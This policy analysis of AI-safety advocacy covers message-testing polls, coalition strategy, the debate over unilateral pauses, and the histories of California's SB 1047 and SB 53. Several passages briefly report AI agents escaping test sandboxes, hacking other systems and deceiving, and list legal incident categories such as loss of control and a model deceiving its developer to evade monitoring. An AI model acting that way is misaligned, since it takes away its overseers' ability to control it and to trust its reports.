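The most popular framing may lead to a law that does little to prevent catastrophe. Limits on chatbots for minors protect children, but they don't cover a model that a company uses only internally to speed up research. Chip controls address the risk more directly because they affect who can train a frontier model. But groups that argue for them on national security grounds usually accept the race with China, as the CAIS Action Fund does.

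Human control is the broadest of the six messages. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, now runs a Pro-Human AI Declaration and a campaign called Protect What's Human. After the November 2026 elections, Michael Kleinman, its head of US policy, announced in *Statement* (2026) that "the pro-human movement is winning". A pastor and a trade unionist can both support something called pro-human, but a legislator can't work out from the label what to put in a bill.

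### What the message tests found

Messages about extinction have tested poorly with the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a November 2025 paper, reports a test on 1,063 people in which risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives.

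The Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, got a similar result from a randomized trial in March 2026. It had 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100, the lowest of all the harms, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. The score is a rough guide at best, because people often say they will act and then don't. The post adds that PauseAI's biggest protest, in London that February, drew only about 300 people.

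Both tests came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and made the idea of losing control less abstract. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups that the research firm held in July and August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each phrase. Engagious found that one sequence of topics worked with conservative and liberal men and women. It starts with current problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then turns to an OpenAI model that escaped its "sandbox", hacked others and engaged in deception, and ends with future catastrophe.

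Focus groups are small and their members are not a random sample, so this is better evidence about how to structure a speech than about how many people it would persuade. Still, it suggests that advocates can keep catastrophe in the message if they don't open with it. The extinction message may also recruit a few very committed people even if it doesn't interest most others. Brad Carson, co-founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that politics is about building coalitions of voters who care intensely, even when they are a small part of the electorate.

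Some messages also appeal more to one party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026 and found that 41% of those with jobs worried about losing work or hours to AI. The figure was 50% among Democrats and 32% among Republicans. More people are uneasy about AI in general. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports a poll of voters in which 36% called AI a big threat and 35% called it concerning, while 21% found it intriguing and 8% exciting. The institute, which promotes marriage and family life, also tested quotations from public figures, removing the speakers' names so that respondents would judge only the words.

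### How wording changes the result

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which polls the public and argues for AI regulation, asked likely voters two versions of a question about a local data center. In the first version, voters could ban the data center or let it open with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. In the second, the alternative to a ban was a data center with mandatory safeguards, including rules on safety, security and extreme risks. Support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data center.

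The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a sample of 1,007 and a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The 19-point drop is too large to be chance, because it would be more than twice the margin of error for the difference even if only half the sample had answered each version. An opponent of data centers could accurately quote the first figure and a developer the second.

The same poll tested eight wordings of a question about government oversight of AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. An advocate who quotes the 59% figure to a skeptical legislator can still claim a majority, and an opponent is much less likely to have a lower figure from the same poll to cite. The AI Policy Institute explains that most of the poll's policy questions paired each option with the strongest objection to it, which makes respondents less likely to agree with an option just because it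 sounds good. Respondents preferred required review of AI models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

None of these questions measures how much voters care. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 *New York Times*/Siena poll that let voters name any issue, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centers as the most important for their vote. An NBC exit poll then found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The results differ so much because the first poll allowed one answer and the second asked about AI by name. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that even more voters called other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, crucial or major factors.

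### How a coalition comes together

AI is a promising subject for a coalition because neither party has fully taken a side. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, begin by observing that AI is not yet strongly polarizing in advanced democracies. The AI Policy Institute's poll found negligible differences between the parties.

An advocacy network can address each party through a separate organization. Public First, the main election network of the AI Safety camp, supports Democrats through a committee called Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through one called Defending Our Values, as Gage describes. A Republican legislator can then work with a Republican organization without seeming to join a progressive cause. However, each audience can also read the advertisements meant for the other, so the messages may differ in emphasis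 but can't contradict each other.

Another method is to ask for little. ARI's September 2026 letter to the Senate made three minimum demands and left child chatbot rules and whistleblower protections for later. That probably made it easier for both the Institute for Family Studies and Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, to sign.

Each kind of ally brings something that a young safety group lacks:

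- Family-policy groups have standing with social conservatives.
- Unions have members and money. The American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, a professors' union, support Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that opposes candidates with AI-industry backing.
- Consumer groups know how to argue that a company should not write the safety rules for its own product.
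- Faith leaders can talk about human dignity without sounding like lobbyists. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, as did the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck.

Allies may also take up the safety groups' own cause. Design It For Us, which young people founded to make social media safer, now warns in its petition about loss-of-control incidents and companies racing to automate AI research.

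Association with other groups can also hurt an advocacy organization. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat purportedly made by an activist from Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. PauseAI US added that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. A family-policy group deciding whether to sign a letter may confuse organizations with such similar names.

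### Whether to join the fight against data centers

Local opponents of data centers are the largest group of possible allies. In November 2026, voters in ten states voted against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data center capacity.

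Campaigns against data centers unite left-wing and right-wing populists, which few AI bills have done. They also relate to the safety groups' concerns, since training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, which data centers supply. An advocate who wants to slow AI down could reasonably see a blocked data center as a small success.

But many of the neighbors are fighting about electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. A developer could satisfy them by building its own power plant or choosing another county, and still train the same model. Newton (2026) argues in *The AI backlash needs a plan* that laboratories will respond to bans by moving data centers to other states, other countries or even space. He compares the backlash to the campaign against social media companies, in which Congress held years of angry hearings but never agreed on what "safe" meant and passed almost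 nothing.

Joining a campaign against data centers could also lose a safety group some of its other allies. The group would struggle to tell Republicans who worry about China that America must keep its lead in AI while opposing the data centers that lead depends on. It could also put off construction unions, which often want the work.

The AI Policy Institute's paired questions suggest a compromise in which data centers can open if the companies that use them accept safety rules. More voters chose that than chose a ban. But a county zoning board can't test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so the rules would have to come from a state or from Congress. The local campaigns are therefore a poor substitute for a safety law, and are most useful to safety groups as evidence that voters are angry. A group that joins them will probably lose many of its new allies once they have stopped the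 construction.

### Ask developers to stop, or help the careful ones lead?

In autumn 2026 advocates also argued about what safety-minded AI companies should do. The blogger Scott Alexander started the argument with a post against a position he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that SURA's supporters believe a company worried about AI risk must stop even if its rivals continue, its worried employees should quit, and a worried country should restrict AI even if China does not.

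*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The dispute is about what to do if both fail. Alexander wants to keep a fallback in which a careful company builds the most powerful systems first, uses its lead to make them safe and releases them as late as it can. This fallback is unavailable if the careful companies have already stopped.

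The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports Alexander on similar grounds. Monitoring and delay cost money, and a company can afford them only if it is ahead. If the leaders paused, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, so he has less reason to hurry. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

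The fallback depends on how large the lead would be. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic, the company that most openly defends this approach, to have a lead of less than a month. It is difficult to see how a company could, in that time, solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. But CA23 grants that Anthropic's commercial success gives it influence over policy and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

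Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning itself in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that Alexander's fallback amounts to the plan of technologists who openly want America to dominate AI, because both groups believe they are the good guys and should therefore build dangerous AI quickly. Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is less sure whether building it can ever be right, but holds that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary.

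In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops frontier training, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes training if nobody follows. This answers much of the worry about losing the lead for good, but the pause itself could still badly hurt a company that is only a few weeks ahead. Mowshowitz says Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen, and he accepts it. But he expects that reasonable calls to stop will help even the fallback, partly because resignations draw public attention to the danger.

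Whether a lobbying group wants Anthropic to lead or to stop affects how it treats AI companies more than which bills it supports. Both sides can work for an international pause or for outside audits. But a group that wants Anthropic to lead will welcome its money and testimony, which may embarrass a group that wants it to stop. The disagreement also touches on how far to involve the public. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks many of her colleagues are too afraid of doing so, as though the public might do anything once roused. She considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

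### Persuade both parties, or punish opponents?

The other dispute is about how to treat politicians. Public First wants both parties to champion the issue. Gage contrasts it with a "punish lane" of populist groups that want to make taking AI-industry money politically damaging and make the Democrats the party that opposes the industry.

On October 7, 2026, Guardrails Action warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The same day, Guardrails Alliance announced $1.2 million of advertising against three House candidates backed by Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC. The advertising targeted members of both parties, two Republicans and one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against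 AI-backed candidates*).

The argument for threatening legislators is that the industry was already doing so. Leading the Future had raised more than $140 million, over a hundred times what Guardrails Alliance was about to spend, and a legislator who fears only one side will usually give in to it. Pressure can also work on donors. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation from Leading the Future after tech workers objected. All three candidates lost in November, but two were Republicans in a Democratic landslide, so their defeats are weak evidence that the advertisements worked.

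The case for persuasion rests on the Senate's rules. The morning after the election, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 seats. Even then, a contested AI bill would need four Republican votes to reach 60, and a Republican president's signature. Republicans who have seen safety groups help defeat their colleagues may vote for the bill out of fear, or they may decide that AI safety is a Democratic cause. The bill would also need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who broke away, and *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicts that the new majority will fracture because so many different types of Democrats won.

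## Sponsoring a state bill: California's SB 1047

In 2024 three organizations sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. It passed both houses of the legislature by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The campaign was mostly an argument about what the bill's text meant, and the text changed several times during it.

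### The author and the sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of SB 1047 in September 2023 to gather comments and introduced the bill the following February. In a public letter that July, Wiener (2024) wrote that his office had held hundreds of conversations about the bill with founders, large companies, academics and open-source developers. The start-up incubator Y Combinator, which became one of the bill's main opponents, was among the first he approached.

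The sponsors were the CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic power rather than AI safety. The Action Fund argued from public safety and national security, and Encode spoke for young people. When the Senate passed the bill in May, Economic Security California Action (2024) led its announcement with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. CalCompute gave legislators who doubted the risk of catastrophe another reason to vote for the bill.

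The sponsors also had to defend the bill's text. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund wrote a public guide to the August amendments, and the campaign published rebuttals of opponents' letters on its website.

By a hearing on June 18, 39 organizations had registered support and 19 had registered opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). The supporters were mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies, but they also included the California council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU). The opponents were mostly trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce. They included the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply traffic barriers. The Chamber could evidently recruit businesses with no stake in frontier models, while the sponsors had few such allies.

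### What the bill would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the thresholds for operations, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

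The committee estimated in June that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computing power set by the bill's main threshold, so the bill was aimed at the next generation of models.

Its central concept was "critical harm", which had four forms:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
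- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown requirement applied to training and to the copies that the developer controlled. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact it to protect trade secrets and public safety.

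Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. SB 1047 was much stronger than a disclosure law because it prohibited the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

Under the bill, an independent auditor would check each developer's compliance every year from 2026, and the developer would have to publish a redacted report. A senior officer would have to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Cloud companies would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

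The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages and court orders. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies.

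Employees could report violations to the attorney general or the labor commissioner without retaliation. They could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even one below the thresholds. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

SB 1047 would only have created a 14-member group to report on how the state might build CalCompute, and even that required money in a later budget. In *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Economic Security California Action made CalCompute sound much more certain than it was, calling it "a new public cloud computing infrastructure".

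### Amendments before August

The version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or expected to perform as well as one, with no dollar threshold (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). Before training, a developer would have to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities and, if it could, certify this under penalty of perjury. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards and review the certificates.

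Wiener added the $100 million threshold after start-ups worried that the bill would cover them. By early June, a "limited duty exemption" had replaced the original safety determination, but a developer still had to judge a model before training it. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers cannot test a model that does not yet exist. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, a critic named Lengerich made a similar objection to swearing an oath about future risks.

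The Assembly privacy committee agreed with the Chamber and removed the exemption. This solved the logical problem but subjected every developer of a covered model to the full set of duties. The committee also narrowed the shutdown requirement for modified copies outside the developer's control, as open-source developers had wanted. It strengthened the bill by making audits compulsory and by replacing an instruction to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a clear ban. The Chamber acknowledged the progress on open source but remained opposed.

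### The August bargain

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if the committee made a long list of changes. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to penalize a company for an inadequate protocol before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It doubted that a new state agency would do better. It proposed letting companies write whatever protocol they thought best and having them share liability if a defect in it led to a catastrophe.

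Anthropic wanted developers to remain responsible for other people's misuse of their models. In its letter, the company argued that a developer can train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas a laptop manufacturer cannot stop a terrorist from using its product to plan one.

Deterrence has a weakness when the harm is mass casualties, because a penalty comes too late and may exceed what the company can pay. The opposing worry is that officials would lock in bad practices while the science is young. Wiener mostly accepted Anthropic's view, and on August 15 the committee passed an amended bill. The table combines letters from the bill's critics with Calvin's explanations for each change, taken from *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

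| Change in August | Who had pressed for it | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Anthropic and other industry critics | An existing agency took over three main duties, under a board enlarged from five members to nine |
| No penalty of perjury | Anthropic, Y Combinator, the investor Andreessen Horowitz | A signed statement of compliance |
| Civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic | Court orders before any harm |
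| "Reasonable care" in place of "reasonable assurance" | Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz had criticized the old standard | A duty to prevent unreasonable risks |
| A $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Anthropic, open-source developers | Duties for anyone who spent more |
| Specific tests recorded before release, not before training | Anthropic | A testing procedure in the protocol |
| No compulsory public price lists for models and computing power | Anthropic, start-ups, larger companies | Nothing |
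| Published protocols, with redactions | Anthropic | The attorney general's access to full copies |

Anthropic did not get everything it asked for. Cloud companies still had to check their customers, the deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours rather than the 15 days Anthropic had requested, and the whistleblower rules remained broader than it wanted. Auditors also became subject to binding state rules, which Anthropic had not requested. Wiener said the amendments did not meet every request, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

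Anthropic (2024) made the clearest change of position six days later, in a letter telling Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It added that it was not certain of this, and it did not ask him to sign. On August 19, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. The National Venture Capital Association asked for a veto in September (NVCA (2024)). By the end, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

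Wiener and the sponsors had given up most of the state's power to punish developers for bad safety protocols before any harm occurred, and had won lukewarm approval from one large developer. But they kept the ban on dangerous releases, the audits and the protection for whistleblowers.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters noted that the leading companies had already promised to test their models. Wiener argued that a promise can lapse when a company changes its leadership or faces a new competitor, and that a law would hold the company to it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research laid much of the groundwork for modern AI, endorsed the bill. In a statement included in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Hinton argued that nobody had foreseen how fast the technology would advance and that California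 was a natural place to begin regulating it.

The privacy committee opened its analysis of SB 1047 with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The letter asked companies to change their practices, but two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, also supported the bill. Other supporters included the SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than 120 Hollywood celebrities.

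The Chamber of Commerce wanted the state to regulate risky uses of AI, not the technology. Y Combinator and about 140 start-ups argued that responsibility for misuse belongs with the people who misuse a model, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Google warned in a letter that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

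The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the investors' case at greatest length. In an August 2 reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) made the industry's usual points about compliance costs for start-ups and competition with China. It added that criminal law already covered bioweapons and cyberattacks, and that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate commerce. The point about criminal law does not address part of the bill's purpose, which was to make developers take precautions before a criminal used their models.

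Many academics opposed the bill too, including Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Ion Stoica and Yann LeCun, who was also Meta's chief AI scientist. One of their main worries was its effect on open models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can't recall a downloaded copy or supervise its use, but SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for guarding against dangerous versions that others made with less than the threshold amount of fine-tuning.

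The privacy committee, which supported the bill, took this problem seriously. It cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and noted that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens could start to change an OpenAI model's behavior. Someone might therefore remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to shift responsibility away from its original developer. The August amendments reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. They required only reasonable care and limited liability to harms that the developer's own model had caused or materially enabled. If a future open model could materially help someone make a bioweapon, reasonable care might still mean never releasing it for download. The bill's supporters could accept that result, but people who valued open models for research and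 competition often could not.

### Claims that did not match the text

Fortune (2024) quoted Wiener in July as saying he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". Some of the bitterness came from disputes that anyone could settle by reading the bill, and both sides made mistakes.

Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. At the time, the bill required a certificate under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly making a false statement, so a mistaken forecast would not qualify. Even a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about this. It made a better argument, that officers would have to judge vague risks under threat of prosecution and would protect themselves by listing every danger they could imagine.

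a16z also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The duties fell on a "developer", which the June text already limited to someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. The firm then counted three existing models that exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, as a sign that the bill would soon reach many companies. That number applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the firm had counted the computing power used in the models' original training.

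On the shutdown requirement, a16z was right about the bill's wording. Wiener had written that the requirement applied only to models within a developer's control, but the June definition applied that limit to modified versions of a model and not to the model itself. The final text added "controlled by a developer" to fix this.

Wiener also wrote incorrectly in his letter that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe had occurred. The text at the time also allowed legal action over an imminent threat to public safety, and Calvin's guide presents the limit on penalties in cases without harm as a new concession in August.

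The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could escape the law by leaving California. Y Combinator wrote that the law would not apply to companies outside the state, and Wiener answered that it covered any developer doing business in California. The bill's final definition of a developer mentions neither where a company is located nor where it does business. Courts would probably have required some connection to California, so a company that sold its model there could hardly have relied on moving its headquarters to Texas to avoid the law.

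According to the campaign's reply, *Setting the Record Straight*, members of Congress wrote that the bill would make developers follow federal testing guidance that did not yet exist. This claim fitted the April version, which required developers to implement such guidance, but the June amendments required them only to consider it.

### The polls and the votes

The sponsors presented the bill as popular. David Binder Research found that 77 percent of likely voters supported SB 1047, in a poll for the Center for AI Safety, the charity linked to one of the sponsors. The center commissioned the poll before the August amendments, so the figure is weak evidence of what Californians thought of the final bill. Question wording can also shift such results considerably, as it did in the AI Policy Institute's later poll.

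The legislature's votes are firmer evidence of support, though also of growing resistance.

| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate, first vote | 32 | 1 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, on the amended bill | 30 | 9 |

The counts announced on the day were slightly different. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, gave the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, and the office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the final Senate vote as 29 to 9.

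Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though the bill had become easier on developers. Three months of industry lobbying is a likely cause. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. The deadline for an override passed on November 30.

### Newsom's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected to the bill's approach but rejected two common industry arguments. He disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and he accepted that California might need to act without Congress.

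Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", because small specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He described the bill's coverage accurately. The state agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million minimum. Yet the minimum was meant to protect start-ups, and a bill without it would have faced even more opposition from them. Newsom did not propose another way to decide which models to cover.

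He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Those questions matter for AI that screens job applicants or controls a power station, but they are less useful for the harms SB 1047 addressed, since a person may ask a general-purpose model for help with a bioweapon through an ordinary chat window.

Newsom added in his veto message that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's duties did apply to a whole model, even one that people mostly used to summarize email, but they concerned only critical harm and set no standards for the summaries. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly required developers to have, publish and follow a safety policy.

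Newsom also asked for rules that were based on evidence and could keep pace with the technology. The bill provided for some of this. It would have required the agency to update the compute thresholds every year, using scientific literature and evidence about which models were dangerous, and to keep its guidance consistent with that of the federal AI Safety Institute. A defender of the veto could answer that the bill's basic reliance on training cost was fixed in law, and that nobody yet knew how well cost predicted danger.

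### Why the bill failed

Newsom may have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave in his message. He wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, so he was not against regulating AI in general. Wiener found the message inconsistent because it faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also complained that the governor's office had not offered these criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill. The bill had included the compute threshold since at least April and the cost threshold since at least June.

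Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the technology industry's money and influence for the veto. The industry did fight hard, and Newsom began his case against the bill by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That shows he cared about the industry's success, as any California governor would, but not that its lobbying changed his mind.

Opposition within Newsom's party may have made a veto easier. Representative Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill, as did Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and other California Democrats in Congress. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely reports that Pelosi cited Li and fellow members of Congress, and that OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its letter asking for a veto. If Newsom saw these as separate objections, he would have overestimated how many people had examined the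 bill's text. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li would help lead a group advising the state on AI safeguards.

Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters, writing in its August letter that they had underrated the importance of avoiding needless burdens "until very late in the process". The history of the amendments partly supports this. The perjury penalty and the price lists did little to prevent catastrophe, but they stayed in the bill until August, after the start-ups had organized against it. Wiener's defense was that he had asked Y Combinator and a16z for detailed proposals and had received none by July. Lengerich disagreed, saying that start-ups had talked to Wiener's office early and went public because the changes did not satisfy them.

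These explanations are compatible, and the public record does not show which was decisive. The sponsors won majorities in both houses, but their most consequential failure was probably not learning what Governor Newsom would sign. He had a month to decide after the final vote, and during that time opponents needed to persuade only him.

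## Rewriting the bill after a veto: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice, and Senator Wiener used their report as the outline for a second bill. SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risk but does not let the state stop a dangerous release. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to bring it much closer to California's law.

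### The working group's advice

Newsom chose three leaders for the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know and outsiders check it.

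The group mainly argued that the public knew too little about what developers did. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31 percent for openness about how they reduced risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects after release. Without such information, a legislature cannot tell whether it needs stricter rules. The group compared this lack of information to the tobacco industry's suppression of independent research on smoking, but added that AI companies do not necessarily share that industry's motives.

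The group also argued that lawmakers should not wait for a disaster, since people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. Evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on one test, and OpenAI expected that its models would soon help novices create known biological threats.

SB 53 followed much of the advice, but not all of it.

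| Working group's advice | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|
| Publish safety practices, security practices and test results | Adopted, with redactions |
| Require developers to report incidents and let users report them too | Adopted |
| Protect whistleblowers, and consider covering more than violations of law | Adopted for some employees, not for contractors |
| Have independent parties assess risks, and protect researchers who test models | Developers disclose how they use outside assessors, but need not use any |
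| Avoid relying on compute alone or on generic measures of company size | Compute threshold plus a revenue threshold |
| Keep thresholds easy to revise | A state department recommends changes each year, and the legislature decides |

The missing audits were a late concession. An earlier version would have required annual audits from 2030, which gave the small auditing industry time to grow. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's authors dropped the audits to address opponents' concerns. Other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. Most of these changes were published on September 5, about a week before the final vote. The Senate first passed the bill 37 to 0 but approved the weakened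 version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

Three trade associations, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, quoted the working group to oppose the bill. They argued that a revenue threshold misses some of the risk because a small company can build a dangerous model. They quoted the group accurately, but Bommasani and colleagues had also written that a revenue threshold might suit a law meant to spare start-ups. Dropping the threshold would have revived the start-ups' complaints about SB 1047.

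### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the full text, applies the 10^26 threshold to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model of that size. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts toward the total. The $500 million test for a "large" developer uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to explain how the company:

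- decides which capabilities are dangerous
- tests for them and chooses safeguards
- uses outside assessors
- protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft
- manages the risks of models that it uses only internally

The law sets no standard for any of these, so an honest description of weak safeguards would satisfy it. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

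Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer can limit the report to basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

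Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

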